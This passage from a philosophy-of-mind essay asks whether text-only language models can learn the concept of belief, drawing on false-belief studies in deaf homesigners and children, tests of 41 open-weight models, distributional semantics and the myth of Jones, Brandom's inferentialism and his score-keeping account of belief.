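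The homesigners could tell what another person saw on the far side of a card. They also passed a test in which an experimenter photographed a toy duck on a chair, laid the print face down and replaced the duck with a truck. When asked what the photograph would show, all four indicated the duck. They could therefore ignore what was on the chair now and answer based on what had been there earlier.

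The false-belief test required very little language and began by giving participants false beliefs. Each participant saw plates with one, two and four cookies, picked the plate with four as the best, and then discovered that those four were fake. Each also matched a matchbox with a candle or a pack of cigarettes, and then found that the matchbox contained a key. Next, a newcomer secretly working with the experimenters faced the same choices, and participants earned money for correctly predicting what the newcomer would pick. Gagne and Coppola gave the same test to signers from the first cohort and to hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling.

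| Group | Average schooling | Passed with cookies | Passed with matchbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0.5 years | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-cohort signers | 10.5 years | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 0.4 years | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Everyone who failed remembered what they had discovered and answered as if the newcomer knew it too. They predicted that the newcomer would choose the plate with two real cookies, or would match the matchbox with a lock.

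This counts against the idea that perception and experience alone can give people a working concept of false belief. The homesigners had bodies, families and decades of watching what others do. They had also just made the same mistake that the newcomer was about to make. A text-only model has none of this, and critics often give that as the reason it cannot understand people.

The evidence is thin, however. Half of each comparison group also failed the cookie test. If each homesigner had the same even chance of passing, all four would still fail one time in 16. Lack of schooling can't fully explain the homesigners' results, since the Spanish speakers had no more schooling. But the experimenters could hear, and Gagne and Coppola note that deaf people may learn to assume that hearing people know things deaf people don't. They also accept that a test of where people look, which doesn't ask for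 a prediction, might detect an understanding that their test missed. In *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018) again reported that homesigners passed tests of visual perspective but showed limited understanding of false beliefs.

It is also unclear what kind of language helps. Five of the six first-cohort signers had taken the same test about ten years earlier and had not improved since, although Pyers and Senghas had found some progress in this cohort over two years. Gagne and Coppola suggest that the first cohort's signing offered too few verbs like "believe" and "know".

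### Deaf and hearing children

Between 5 and 10 percent of deaf children have deaf parents who sign, and these children learn sign language from birth. Most of the others have hearing parents who don't sign, so they learn it later if at all. Woolfe, Want and Siegal, in *Signposts to Development*, compared native and late signers in two studies, with 100 and 39 participants. The tests used pictures of people's thoughts to keep verbal demands low. The late signers did worse, even after the researchers accounted for grammar, spatial ability and executive functioning (roughly, the ability to plan and hold back a response). Since both groups were deaf, deafness itself could not explain the difference.

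*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) found that deaf children with delayed language did better or worse on false-belief tests depending on their vocabulary and their grasp of clauses like "that Fred went to the movies". These language skills predicted performance even on tests designed to need as few words as possible. According to the paper, failing to understand the test question is therefore not these children's main problem.

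*Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (2025), a review, describes a study that does not fit this pattern. Among deaf young adults, neither skill in sign language nor the age at which they had learned it predicted how well they did on harder tasks, such as understanding sarcasm and beliefs about beliefs. The reviewers criticise the study for including participants who got the control questions wrong and for using a format that may have depended on written language.

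Research on hearing children, like most of the research on deaf children, links language ability to false-belief understanding. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Karen Milligan, Janet Astington and Lisa Ain Dack combined 104 studies of nearly 9,000 children under seven. They found a moderate to large relation between the two, which remained when they controlled for age. Early language predicted later false-belief understanding better than early false-belief understanding predicted later language.

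What children hear about thinking seems to matter in particular. *Mothers' cognitive references to 2-year-olds predict theory of mind* followed 105 children and measured how often their mothers referred to thinking and knowing when the children were two. These references predicted the children's false-belief understanding at six and their scores at ten on a test about characters' behaviour in stories. The researchers controlled for the children's own language and false-belief scores at three, but mothers who talk a lot about thinking may differ from other mothers in ways that also affect their children.

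An experiment can avoid that problem. In a study published in 2003, Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello trained three-year-olds over three sessions. Some children handled deceptive objects, which look like one thing and turn out to be another, while an adult talked with them about the two ways of seeing each object. Others practised sentences with embedded clauses and saw no deceptive objects. Both groups improved on false-belief tests, and children who received both kinds of training improved most. Children who handled the deceptive objects without the talk did not improve. Like the homesigners with the fake cookies, they had been fooled by appearances, but this alone taught them little about how other people could be fooled.

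All these people, though, had others to watch and beliefs of their own. The studies show what language adds to a life among people, but they don't show what it could teach a learner who had only language.

### Infants, apes and people with aphasia

If infants understood false beliefs before they could talk, language could hardly be the source of that understanding. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a woman who had not seen a toy being moved reached for its new location, as though they had expected her to look in the old one. Other researchers found that two-year-olds looked toward the place where a mistaken person was about to search. Geren, Snedeker and Shafto (2017) wrote that a number of recent studies "demonstrate" that infants and toddlers represent the mental states of others.

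Such confidence now looks premature. In 2018, Louisa Kulke and colleagues repeated four well-known tests of anticipatory looking with the original materials. Only one produced the original result reliably, and it stopped doing so when the researchers removed confounds. Results with infants have been similarly mixed. Some evidence also suggests that the early ability, if it exists, depends on conversation. Gagne and Coppola cite research in which 17-month-old deaf infants had difficulty with tests of this kind.

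The evidence from apes relies on the same sort of measure. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues showed apes films in which a person in an ape costume moved or hid while someone else was away. The apes tended to look where the returning person would wrongly search. Many of the same researchers got a positive result with a different design in 2019. If these findings hold up, a creature without language can anticipate what a mistaken person will do. Whether it does so by representing a belief is a separate dispute, because it might instead have learned that people search where they last saw something.

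In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke or other brain injury. He had lost most of his grammar but could still pass false-belief tests. Ian Apperly and colleagues reported a similar case in 2006, though the finding still rests on only a handful of individuals. These people had used language for decades before their injuries, so the cases don't show that anyone can acquire the ability without it. They do suggest that what people learn about belief from language is more than a habit of producing certain sentences, because it can survive the loss of much of their ability to produce sentences.

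### Forty-one language models

A text-only model is in the opposite position to a homesigner, with an enormous amount of language and nobody to watch. Trott and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to test how much a system can learn about belief from language alone. They wrote 12 new stories like Anna's, with 16 versions of each, and compared the model's completions with people's. GPT-3 favoured the right place in 74.5 percent of the 192 passages, while people were right 82.7 percent of the time. OpenAI had tuned that version of GPT-3 on instructions. The largest version without such tuning was right 60.4 percent of the time when it had to produce the next word.

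OpenAI has since withdrawn the model and never published its training data. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the same passages to 41 open-weight models from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. The passages follow the pattern of the keys story, except that in half of them the first character is present for the move. The final sentence either mentions the character's belief ("John thinks the book is in the") or describes a search ("John looks for the book in the"). The versions also differ in which place comes first and which last, but every passage mentions both places twice.

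For each passage, the researchers calculated

log p(start) − log p(end)

where p(start) is the probability that a model gives to the place where the character left the object, and p(end) is the probability that it gives to the place where the object is now. A positive value means that the model favours the old place. They counted a model as sensitive to what the character knew if this value was reliably higher when the character had missed the move.

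Fourteen of the 41 models met this standard. Average accuracy was 56.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best score, 74.5 percent, came from OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters. The version without instruction tuning was among the top performers, so pre-training was enough to produce this result. Because OLMo's training data are public, researchers can test learning from text better with it than with GPT-3.

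Larger models were generally more accurate, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither instruction tuning nor the amount of training text made a significant difference. The largest model in the main sample had 32 billion parameters, but Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger ones, with up to 72 billion. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, but none was more accurate than the best 13-billion-parameter model. Their accuracy ranged from 57.8 to 73.4 percent.

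People's answers depended more on what the character had seen than any model's did. Even after Trott and colleagues accounted for each model's probabilities, knowing whether the character had seen the move improved predictions of people's answers for all 41 models. They infer that human reasoning about beliefs may draw on something other than language statistics, and suggest grounding, social interaction or innate biology. This is more plausible because children encounter far less language than GPT-3 did. According to the 2022 study, a child hears perhaps 30 to 110 million words by age ten, whereas GPT-3 had processed more than 200 billion.

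The gap in accuracy is less certain than it looks. The human figure comes from 613 of 1,156 recruits, after the researchers excluded 513 who had wrongly answered a question about where the object was. Without that exclusion, 73.1 percent of those who named one of the two places were right, slightly below the best models' score. The researchers had planned the exclusion in advance and had good reason for it, because most of the wrong answers named neither place, which suggested inattention. But it means the study compares attentive people with models whose comprehension of each passage nobody checked in the same way. In 2022, GPT-3 had answered both checking questions correctly for 86 percent of the stories.

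### The pull of "thinks"

The word "thinks" affected the results. Models were more likely to choose the book's old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", whether or not John had seen the move. People showed the same bias, and its size was close to the middle of the models' range.

A speaker who is sure that the book is in the basket, and that John is sure of it too, would normally say that John "knows" it is there. Saying that he "thinks" so can suggest that he is wrong. If writers follow this practice, a model can learn from their texts that "thinks" often introduces something false. Trott and colleagues suggest that this is why language statistics can account for the bias in people but not for their full sensitivity to what a character knows. The bias comes from how a word is used, but working out what John saw may require representing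 the whole situation.

In the keys story, then, "drawer" is an easier answer than it seems. A model that associates "thinks" with error would lean toward the drawer even if Anna had watched Ben move the keys, so the version in which she watches him reveals more. But this bias can't explain the overall results. The character misses the move in half of the passages of each kind, so a model that always chose the old place after "thinks" and the new place after "looks for" would be right exactly half the time.

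### Stronger models

None of these models is close to the leading systems of 2026. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* that language models often match or surpass people on stories about characters' beliefs, but have also failed when researchers made simple changes to the stories. The team therefore tested models on games in which a player gains by anticipating an opponent.

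In one game, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, and an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as human players. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned less, but GPT-4.1 caught up when the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before making its own. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents that reasoned at different depths and did better than people.

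These results make it hard to maintain that language models can't act on another player's expectations. They are weaker evidence about beliefs than the name "mentalization" suggests, because the opponents were algorithms that a player could beat by working out their rules. A higher payoff also doesn't require good predictions. When the researchers made Gemini predict the employer's choice first, it earned considerably more, yet its predictions were right less often than chance.

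GPT-5 is also a poor test of the language exposure hypothesis, because its training went beyond text. The best-performing models provide the least evidence about what can be learned from text alone.

### From the right answer to a concept of belief

OLMo's results show that English text contains information about what people in various situations are likely to believe, and that a model can learn some of it by predicting words. This is more than we would expect if beliefs were accessible only to those who can watch people, but it doesn't follow that the model has a concept of belief.

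In their 2022 study, Trott and colleagues describe several ways to interpret such a success. On what they call the duck test view, anything that behaves as if it represents other people's beliefs should count as doing so, to some degree. Someone who accepts the grounding objection will conclude instead that the test is faulty, and on that view no behavioural evidence could settle the question. A third position is that the test works for people but not for models, because the two may reach the same answer by different processes. Researchers can at least investigate this position, but they need an account of what the right process would be.

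In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) model an adult's understanding of minds as a small programming language called memo. Its "knows" statement gives an agent access to the true value of something. Its "thinks" statement creates a separate description of the world, in which things can have different values. That description can contain another "thinks" statement. The language also has rules for what agents do, given what they think and want.

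They then remove "thinks" and a related statement. The reduced language can still represent people who want different things, but it can't represent anyone as mistaken. Suppose a box with a candy label turns out to contain a pencil. Someone reasoning in the reduced language would predict that a friend waiting outside will expect a pencil, because the language can only represent the friend as having access to what is really in the box. Three-year-olds typically make the same mistake, and the homesigners' predictions about the cookies fit this pattern too.

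Chandra and colleagues suggest that a child might acquire "thinks" from natural language, or might adopt it because it predicts people's behaviour better. A language model could acquire it in something like the second way, since training favours whatever improves its predictions of text, including text about mistaken people. But training would equally favour a shortcut that predicted the same text as well. In all 192 passages, the character who misses the move is absent, so a model could do well by associating phrases such as "while he is away" with the first location, without representing anything that all cases of ignorance have in common.

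Research on chimpanzees has faced the same difficulty. The philosopher Marta Halina proposed varying what prevents an individual from seeing, so that its eyes are closed in one experiment, its head is turned in another and a barrier blocks its view in a third. An animal that treats all of these alike is probably responding to the fact that the individual can't see. The keys story could be varied in a similar way. Anna might be asleep on the sofa when Ben moves the keys, or in the room but facing the window. In a third version, she is out, but Ben phones to tell her where he has put them. A model with a general representation of belief should predict "drawer" in the first two versions and "bag" in the third, even though she is away only in the third.

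A distributional account, on which a model gets the concept from patterns in word use, would have to explain how those patterns lead to a representation that general. The representation would also have to combine with what Anna wants, so that the model could predict what she does. Steele and colleagues found a mechanism with one slot for a value and a router that selects between belief and reality. This is a step in that direction, but they tested it on a narrow range of stories.

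The account would also need to explain what makes an attribution wrong. Suppose Anna watches Ben move the keys out of the drawer, and a model still continues "Anna thinks the keys are in the" with "drawer" because writers so often use "thinks" for false beliefs. The answer might be a good prediction of what people write, even though it is mistaken as a claim about Anna. A neighbour who gave the same answer would have misjudged Anna, because he meant to describe her belief rather than predict what English writers would say. If a model's only standard is the text, its answer can't be wrong about Anna in this way.

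## The distributional reply: matching the structure of word spaces to the world

According to the distributional reply to the grounding objection, if text has the same structure as the things people write about, a model that learns this structure would also learn something about those things, such as keys and drawers, and perhaps beliefs. The model could then be wrong about them, so it would have a standard of correctness other than the text. The reply builds on distributional semantics, which characterises a word's meaning by the contexts in which it occurs.

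### Matching words to colours by distance

The simplest version of the approach counts neighbouring words. Suppose that in a small collection of texts, "red" occurs seven times near "fire" and once near "fruit". The counts are seven and four for "orange", and three and one for "blue". We can plot each word's two counts as a point, with "red" at (7, 1), "orange" at (7, 4) and "blue" at (3, 1). The distance is 3 from "red" to "orange", 4 from "red" to "blue", and √(4² + 3²) = 5 from "orange" to "blue".

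Language models learn vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of counting neighbours. Words that occur in similar contexts still get similar vectors, because they lead to similar predictions. People may learn partly in this way too. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, point out that co-occurrence is one source of new concepts for people, alongside seeing, tasting and grasping.

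The pattern of distances between the points may resemble something in the world, even though the point (7, 1) doesn't resemble red paint. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, calls this resemblance a second-order similarity.

Suppose a paint card has three samples, P, Q and R. People rate the difference between P and Q as 6, between P and R as 8, and between Q and R as 10. Someone who has these ratings and the distances between the words, but has never seen the card, can compare all six ways of matching words to samples:

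| Samples matched to red, orange, blue | red–orange (distance 3) | red–blue (distance 4) | orange–blue (distance 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| P, R, Q | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Q, P, R | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Q, R, P | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| R, P, Q | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| R, Q, P | 10 | 8 | 6 |

In the first row, every rating is exactly twice the distance between the words. No other row has a constant ratio, so the best guess is that P is red, Q is orange and R is blue. If that is correct, the distances have connected the words to the right colours without anyone pointing at a sample.

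This works only because the three distances differ. Suppose the vectors for "north", "east", "south" and "west" form a square. Turning the square by 90 degrees or flipping it over leaves all the distances unchanged, so eight matchings between the words and the actual directions fit equally well. Large vocabularies are less symmetrical, but their distances also match the world less exactly.

### Evidence from colours, directions and translation

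In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied the colour terms of real models trained on text. Lyre cites the study as showing that the structure of colour perception can be reconstructed from such models. The researchers consider a perfect match unlikely, because many things besides perception influence how people use colour words. In the invented counts, for example, "orange" occurs near "fruit" partly because it is also the name of a fruit.

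*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) describes a test even closer to the paint card. The researchers compared people's judgements of how similar colours are with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and matched the two sets without using labels. But GPT-4 is a poor test of what a model can learn from text alone, because it was also trained on images.

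To test directions, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few examples of words such as "left" in small grid worlds written out as text, then tested them on related words such as "right". According to Lyre, a few examples were enough for a model to reproduce whole conceptual spaces, even when the researchers rotated them. Success in a rotated world suggests that the model wasn't just repeating familiar descriptions. But it also means that what the model had learned from text was compatible with more than one orientation, as in the compass example, and the researchers' examples settled which way "left" pointed.

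Translation between languages provides evidence on a larger scale. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) writes that researchers first needed a few known translations, such as the numbers from 1 to 50 or a few dozen loan words, to line up the word spaces of two languages. Later methods needed none. They use one network to move, for example, English vectors into the Spanish space, while a second network is trained to distinguish the moved vectors from real Spanish ones. When the second network can no longer do so, the Spanish word whose vector is nearest to a moved English vector is a candidate translation.

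Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, extended this to encoders, models that turn a whole passage into a single vector. They trained a translator on a million passages encoded by one model and a different million encoded by another, so it never saw the same passage in both forms. They then tested it on new passages in batches of 8,192. For encoders from different model families, the translated vector was closer to the right target than to any other in the batch between 82 and 100 percent of the time, compared with one time in 8,192 for guessing.

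This result depended on the distances between passages. One part of the training rewarded the translator for preserving them. When Jha and colleagues removed that part for one pair of encoders, accuracy fell from 91 percent to zero.

The method was unstable, and the team reported the best of several training runs. It also did worse on unfamiliar material. On medical records, accuracy between model families ranged from 1 to 60 percent. For translations to and from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, accuracy ranged from 0 to 72 percent. The researchers used CLIP only to encode text, so the experiment matched one model's representation of text to another's and never matched text to pictures.

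### From alignment to reference

Søgaard uses results like these to argue that language models have referential semantics, a relation between words and what they are about. He reasons that if models had learned only how words relate to one another, nobody could use them to extract a bilingual dictionary without any translations to start from. Researchers have extracted such dictionaries, so he concludes that the models must have learned more.

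He distinguishes strong from weak referential semantics. A model has the *strong* kind if its words are connected to the world as it is in itself, and the *weak* kind if they are connected to some representation of the world, such as an image model's vectors or recordings of brain activity. He claims empirical support for at least the weak kind.

The argument's first premise is doubtful. Lyre uses chess to show that a thing can have meaning without referring to anything in the world, since a bishop is just the piece that moves diagonally. A matching procedure trained on chess commentaries in English and Spanish might well pair "bishop" with "alfil", because the two words play the same role. Such a pairing wouldn't show that either word refers to anything outside the game.

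A match between two word spaces may not establish reference, even where a shared world explains the match. Scientists can match the ring patterns of two trees without labels because the trees lived through the same droughts. Searle said that people can infer things from a tree's rings although the wood expresses nothing, and he would presumably say the same of two matching trees. English and Spanish word spaces probably match for a similar reason, since their speakers live in much the same world. The match is good evidence that the spaces carry information about the world, but weaker evidence that the vectors are about it.

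Coelho Mollo and Millière would also deny that weak referential semantics is referential grounding, because it only links one representation to another. Søgaard can reply that people generally have access to the world only through representations, so demanding more would count against people too. But how someone gets access to a thing is separate from what her thought is about. Anna sees her keys with her eyes and brain, yet her belief is about the keys, not her visual system.

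### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that if any relation counts, any collection with the right number of members can be given any structure. So if we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know little more than how many things the world contains.

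The paint card shows how this threatens the distributional reply. The "swapped difference" between two samples is the ordinary rating for the pair you get by exchanging P and R and leaving Q alone. The swapped difference between P and Q is 10, because that is the rating for R and Q. Between Q and R it is 6, and between P and R it is still 8. "Red" now fits R, "orange" fits Q and "blue" fits P, because each swapped difference is again exactly twice the distance between the corresponding words. Nothing about the words has changed, but by this measure "red" names the blue sample.

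Things other than colours can also fit the pattern. If we assign 6 to the pair of Anna's keys and her coat, 8 to the keys and her umbrella, and 10 to the coat and the umbrella, the word "red" matches her keys. If a pattern of distances were enough for reference, "red" would refer to all these things at once.

Søgaard answers Newman in a footnote. He first argues that the match isn't trivial because models use a fixed measure of distance, the angle between vectors. But this fixes only the relation between the words, and the swap changed the relation between the samples. He adds that the maps between models and the world are at best homomorphisms, which preserve structure but may merge several things into one. This doesn't help, because a looser match is easier to find.

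His last point is more promising. He requires the relations in what he calls a world model to be interpretable, and swapped difference corresponds to nothing that people recognise. But if a relation counts because people can interpret it, the model's content seems to depend on interpreters again, as the grounding objection claims.

### Natural relations and causal origins

Another reply avoids this problem by allowing only natural relations, those that mark real similarities or help to explain what happens. Whether a relation is natural does not depend on whether anyone classifies it that way. The ordinary difference between P and Q depends on the light they reflect and on how eyes respond to it. The swapped difference and the numbers assigned to the coat and the umbrella explain nothing.

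However, distance in kilometres is a natural relation too, and three villages could easily be 6, 8 and 10 kilometres apart. Such coincidences are common with three words, but a close match between thousands of words and an unrelated set of things would be extremely unlikely. The natural-relations reply therefore becomes stronger as the vocabulary grows.

The distributional reply still has to deal with matches that aren't coincidences. Søgaard lists alignments between language models and models of other languages, image models, databases of facts and measurements of brain activity. The more of these alignments succeed, the better the evidence that language models have learned real structure, but the less that structure can settle which of the matching domains a word is about. "Red" may align very well with the Spanish "rojo", but it refers to a colour, not a Spanish word.

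The causal origin of the structure can rule out some of these candidates. Paint and other coloured things influenced what English speakers wrote, and their writing shaped the model's vectors. The villages had no influence on those vectors, and "rojo" had very little. Lyre combines structure and causes in this way, crediting models with an *indirect causal grounding* because their internal structure resembles the world's and they acquired it from people in direct contact with the world. He adds a functional grounding, which comes from the roles words play relative to one another, and a weak social grounding, which comes from taking part in conversation. All three are matters of degree.

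Lyre illustrates indirect grounding with Papageno, who has grown up in a bare room with a radio, a telephone, and unlimited books and newspapers without pictures. Lyre thinks language models are in essentially the same position. It is hard to deny that Papageno can think about red paint. But he also talks to people on the telephone and has beliefs of his own, some of which he presumably finds to be wrong. The comparison is therefore more helpful for colours than for belief, where a text-only model may lack something Papageno has.

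Adding a causal requirement also reduces the role of structure in fixing reference, since the history of the vectors now rules out the villages. That history doesn't always single out one referent, either. Red paint affects light, the light affects eyes and brains, and these affect what people write. Every step helped to produce the text, and several of them may have much the same structure. Søgaard favours the view that structure fixes what colour words refer to and chains of communication fix what proper names refer to, but "thinks" doesn't clearly belong with either group.

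### The vocabulary of belief

Some kinds of structure are easier to learn from text than others. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,400 English words on 18 scales. Seven scales were non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word's meaning is. Six concerned the senses, and five movements of body parts. For each model and scale, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another.

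| Scales | Comparisons in which models showed no such shortfall |
|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 |

GPT-3.5 and PaLM, the two models trained only on text, account for six of the 16 successes in the first row and none in the other two rows. GPT-4, which was also trained on images, did better than GPT-3.5 mainly on scales related to vision.

Xu and colleagues tested models from 2023 and asked them for ratings instead of measuring distances between their vectors. The weakness may also be partly fixable without a body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites evidence that tuning models on some human ratings considerably improves their sensorimotor judgements. But tuning gives the models more information from people with bodies, so the improvement doesn't show that the original text was enough.

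Nobody can see or touch a belief, but the study doesn't show that models therefore learn about belief well from text. None of the 18 scales concerned belief, and Xu and colleagues found no credible evidence that models' ratings matched people's more closely, overall, for abstract words than for concrete ones. The contrast they found was between kinds of questions about words. A model could rate "mistaken" as abstract and unpleasant, as people do, without representing that a mistaken person will look in the wrong place.

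Applying the distributional reply to belief requires something for the word space around "thinks", "knows" and "is mistaken" to match. One candidate is people's judgements of how similar these words are. A match with those judgements would show that the model classifies states of mind as people do, which would give it weak referential semantics. Strong referential semantics would require the space to match the states themselves, or at least the ways in which people can be right or wrong about their surroundings.

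A version of the symmetry problem arises here. Suppose the keys are in either the drawer or the bag, and Anna thinks they are in one or the other. She is right in two of the four possible cases and mistaken in two. If we swap the keys' actual location with the location Anna believes they are in, the same two cases still count as mistakes. So the pattern of right and mistaken cases is compatible with "Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer" being about the keys, and "the keys are in the drawer" being about her belief. Restricting the match to natural relations doesn't help, because both interpretations use natural relations.

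The keys' location and Anna's belief about it differ in how events affect them. When Ben moves the keys while Anna is out, their location changes but her belief does not. When she wants them, she goes where she believes they are, but she finds them only if they are there. Text contains many such sequences, so a model could learn the difference from them. The better models are sensitive to whether a character saw an object move, which suggests that some have learned part of it. But this is knowledge of how situations develop, which the distances between three words don't capture.

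### One belief on one occasion

Even a perfect match between the vocabulary and the world would not determine what Anna believes. It would ensure that "drawer" is about drawers and "thinks" is about believing, much as a map's legend shows that blue lines are rivers but not where the rivers run. The vocabulary is the same whether Anna misses the move or watches it through the window, but her belief is different.

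Language models also compute new vectors for the words of each text, and these can reflect what has happened in the story. A researcher could apply the paint card method to these vectors by writing many versions of the keys story with different hiding places and measuring the distances between the model's internal states at the end of each. She would then compare these with the distances between the places where Anna thinks the keys are. She would also need to compare them with the distances between the places where the keys really are, because a good match with Anna's beliefs would mean little if the match with the facts were just as good.

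The mechanism Steele and colleagues found suggests that this could easily happen. Belief and reality share a slot, and the distances between its states might match the colours of the cups very well without showing whether a colour was a cup's real one or only the one a character had in mind. That depends on the router, which a researcher comparing only distances within the slot would miss.

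## The inferentialist reply: attributing a belief as keeping track of commitments

"Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer" and "Anna knows the keys are in the drawer" differ by one word, and writers use them in similar contexts. But only the second gives a listener who trusts the speaker a reason to look for the keys there. According to inferential-role semantics, this is a difference in meaning, because the meaning of a sentence is its inferential role: what it follows from, what follows from it and what it excludes. For example, "The keys are in the drawer" follows from "Ben put the keys in the drawer and nobody has touched them since", and it excludes "The keys are in the bag".

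If meaning consists in inferential relations, a text-only model could perhaps learn it, since people write down many inferences. Some inferentialists also explain what it is to attribute a belief, which the distributional reply does not.

### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply to Bender and Koller that reference does not determine meaning even for people. Some meaningful expressions have no referent. Nobody has ever made an aphid-sized accordion, but the phrase is easy to understand. Others, such as "postage stamp", have possible referents too varied for anyone to have considered them all. A country could make its stamps of clear glass or issue them only online, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People would recognise all of these as stamps because they know that, roughly, you pay for a stamp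 and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

On this view, the concept of a stamp consists mainly in its connections to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery. Piantadosi and Hill call these connections its conceptual role and count reference as one optional part of that role. The octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut" because it doesn't know what coconuts look like. But people also lacked part of the role of "water" before they knew that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, and the word still meant something to them.

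Piantadosi and Hill conclude that nobody can tell what a model means from its training data alone, so researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Text could produce the right relations because human thinking produced the text, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity causes them. They also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, but it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

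These comparisons make it plausible that a model could learn conceptual roles from text, but they don't show that any model has done so. Much of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence concerns similarity, such as the match between models' vectors and people's judgements of which words are alike. As Millière and Buckner point out, conceptual role semantics traditionally also requires sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them. A model could place "thinks" and "knows" close together, as people do, and still miss the difference in what follows from each.

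Piantadosi and Hill's example of logical conjunction is more demanding. A symbol means "and" only if it combines with the symbols for "true" and "false" in the right way. They don't say what a symbol would have to do to mean "thinks", but the philosophers Sellars and Robert Brandom do.

### The myth of Jones

In his 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars imagined how people might have begun to talk about thoughts. The people in his story can describe objects and behaviour, and say what someone's words mean and whether they are true, but have no words for thoughts.

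One of them, a genius called Jones, notices that people often act intelligently without speaking. In the keys story, Anna might walk silently to the drawer, just as she would if she had said "My keys are in the drawer". To explain this, Jones proposes that speech is the last stage of a process that begins inside the speaker, and that the earlier stages can happen without speech. He models these inner episodes on sentences, so Anna's episode is about her keys, as her sentence would be. But he adds that the episode involves no hidden tongue and makes no sound. Jones teaches the others to use his theory to explain one another's behaviour, and then their own. With practice, they learn to report their thoughts without first observing their own behaviour.

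Sellars offered this story as a myth, not as history, to show that people could acquire the concept of a thought as part of a theory, without first learning it by looking inward. Searle explains the aboutness of sentences by the aboutness of minds. Sellars agrees that thoughts cause speech, but argues that we understand what it is for a thought to be about something by comparing it with speech.

If Sellars is right, a model would need evidence of what people say and do to learn what "Anna thinks" means, but it wouldn't need to observe its own beliefs first. Text contains plenty of such evidence. The Nicaraguan homesigners' failures on false-belief tests also suggest that having beliefs is not enough to teach someone the concept of belief.

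However, Jones's neighbours could already talk about keys and drawers, and could see Anna cross the room. The myth explains how people with a meaningful language could add talk of thoughts to it, but not how they came to have that language. So a critic can accept everything Sellars says about "thinks" and still deny that a text-only model means anything by "keys".

### Commitment and entitlement

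Brandom developed Sellars's ideas in *Making It Explicit* (1994), starting with assertion. If Anna asserts that her keys are in the drawer, she undertakes a commitment. Others can hold her to what follows from her claim and ask her for reasons. She is entitled to the commitment if she has a good enough reason, such as having put the keys there herself. People keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, and Brandom compares this to keeping score in a game.

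Most of these inferences are what Sellars called material inferences, which people accept because of their subject matter and not their logical form. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give the example of someone who has twenty dollars and concludes that she can buy a twenty-dollar paperback. Formal logic would require further premises, such as that she can get to a bookshop. "Anna left her keys in the drawer and went out, so she thinks they are there" is an inference of the same kind. It fails if Ben phoned to tell her he had moved them, but nobody could list in advance everything that would make it fail.

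For Brandom, to attribute a belief to someone is to assign them a commitment, which the attributor need not share. Suppose Carol watches Ben move the keys from the drawer to the bag. She assigns Anna a commitment to the keys being in the drawer, but she accepts that they are in the bag. Carol counts Anna as mistaken because the two commitments conflict.

This also explains the difference between "thinks" and "knows". To say that Anna knows where the keys are, Carol must assign Anna the commitment, regard her as entitled to it and accept it herself. A listener who trusts Carol can therefore rely on what she says Anna knows, but not on what she says Anna thinks.

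### The keys story as a score sheet

Carol's score sheet changes as the story goes on:

| Event | Anna is committed to | Carol accepts | Carol expects Anna to look in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna puts the keys in the drawer and leaves | Keys in the drawer | Keys in the drawer | The drawer |
| Ben moves the keys while Anna is out | Keys in the drawer | Keys in the bag | The drawer |
| Ben tells Anna, and she believes him | Keys in the bag | Keys in the bag | The bag |

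When Ben moves the keys to his bag, Carol changes only what she herself accepts, because Anna has seen and heard nothing that would change her mind. When Ben tells Anna, Carol changes Anna's entry, because Anna can't accept that the keys are in both places, and having left them in the drawer is no longer a good reason to think they are there. Other entries may have to change too. If Ben's bag is in his car, Anna should stop thinking that her keys are in the house. If Anna thinks Ben is joking, Carol should leave "drawer" in place and record only that Ben has told Anna something else.

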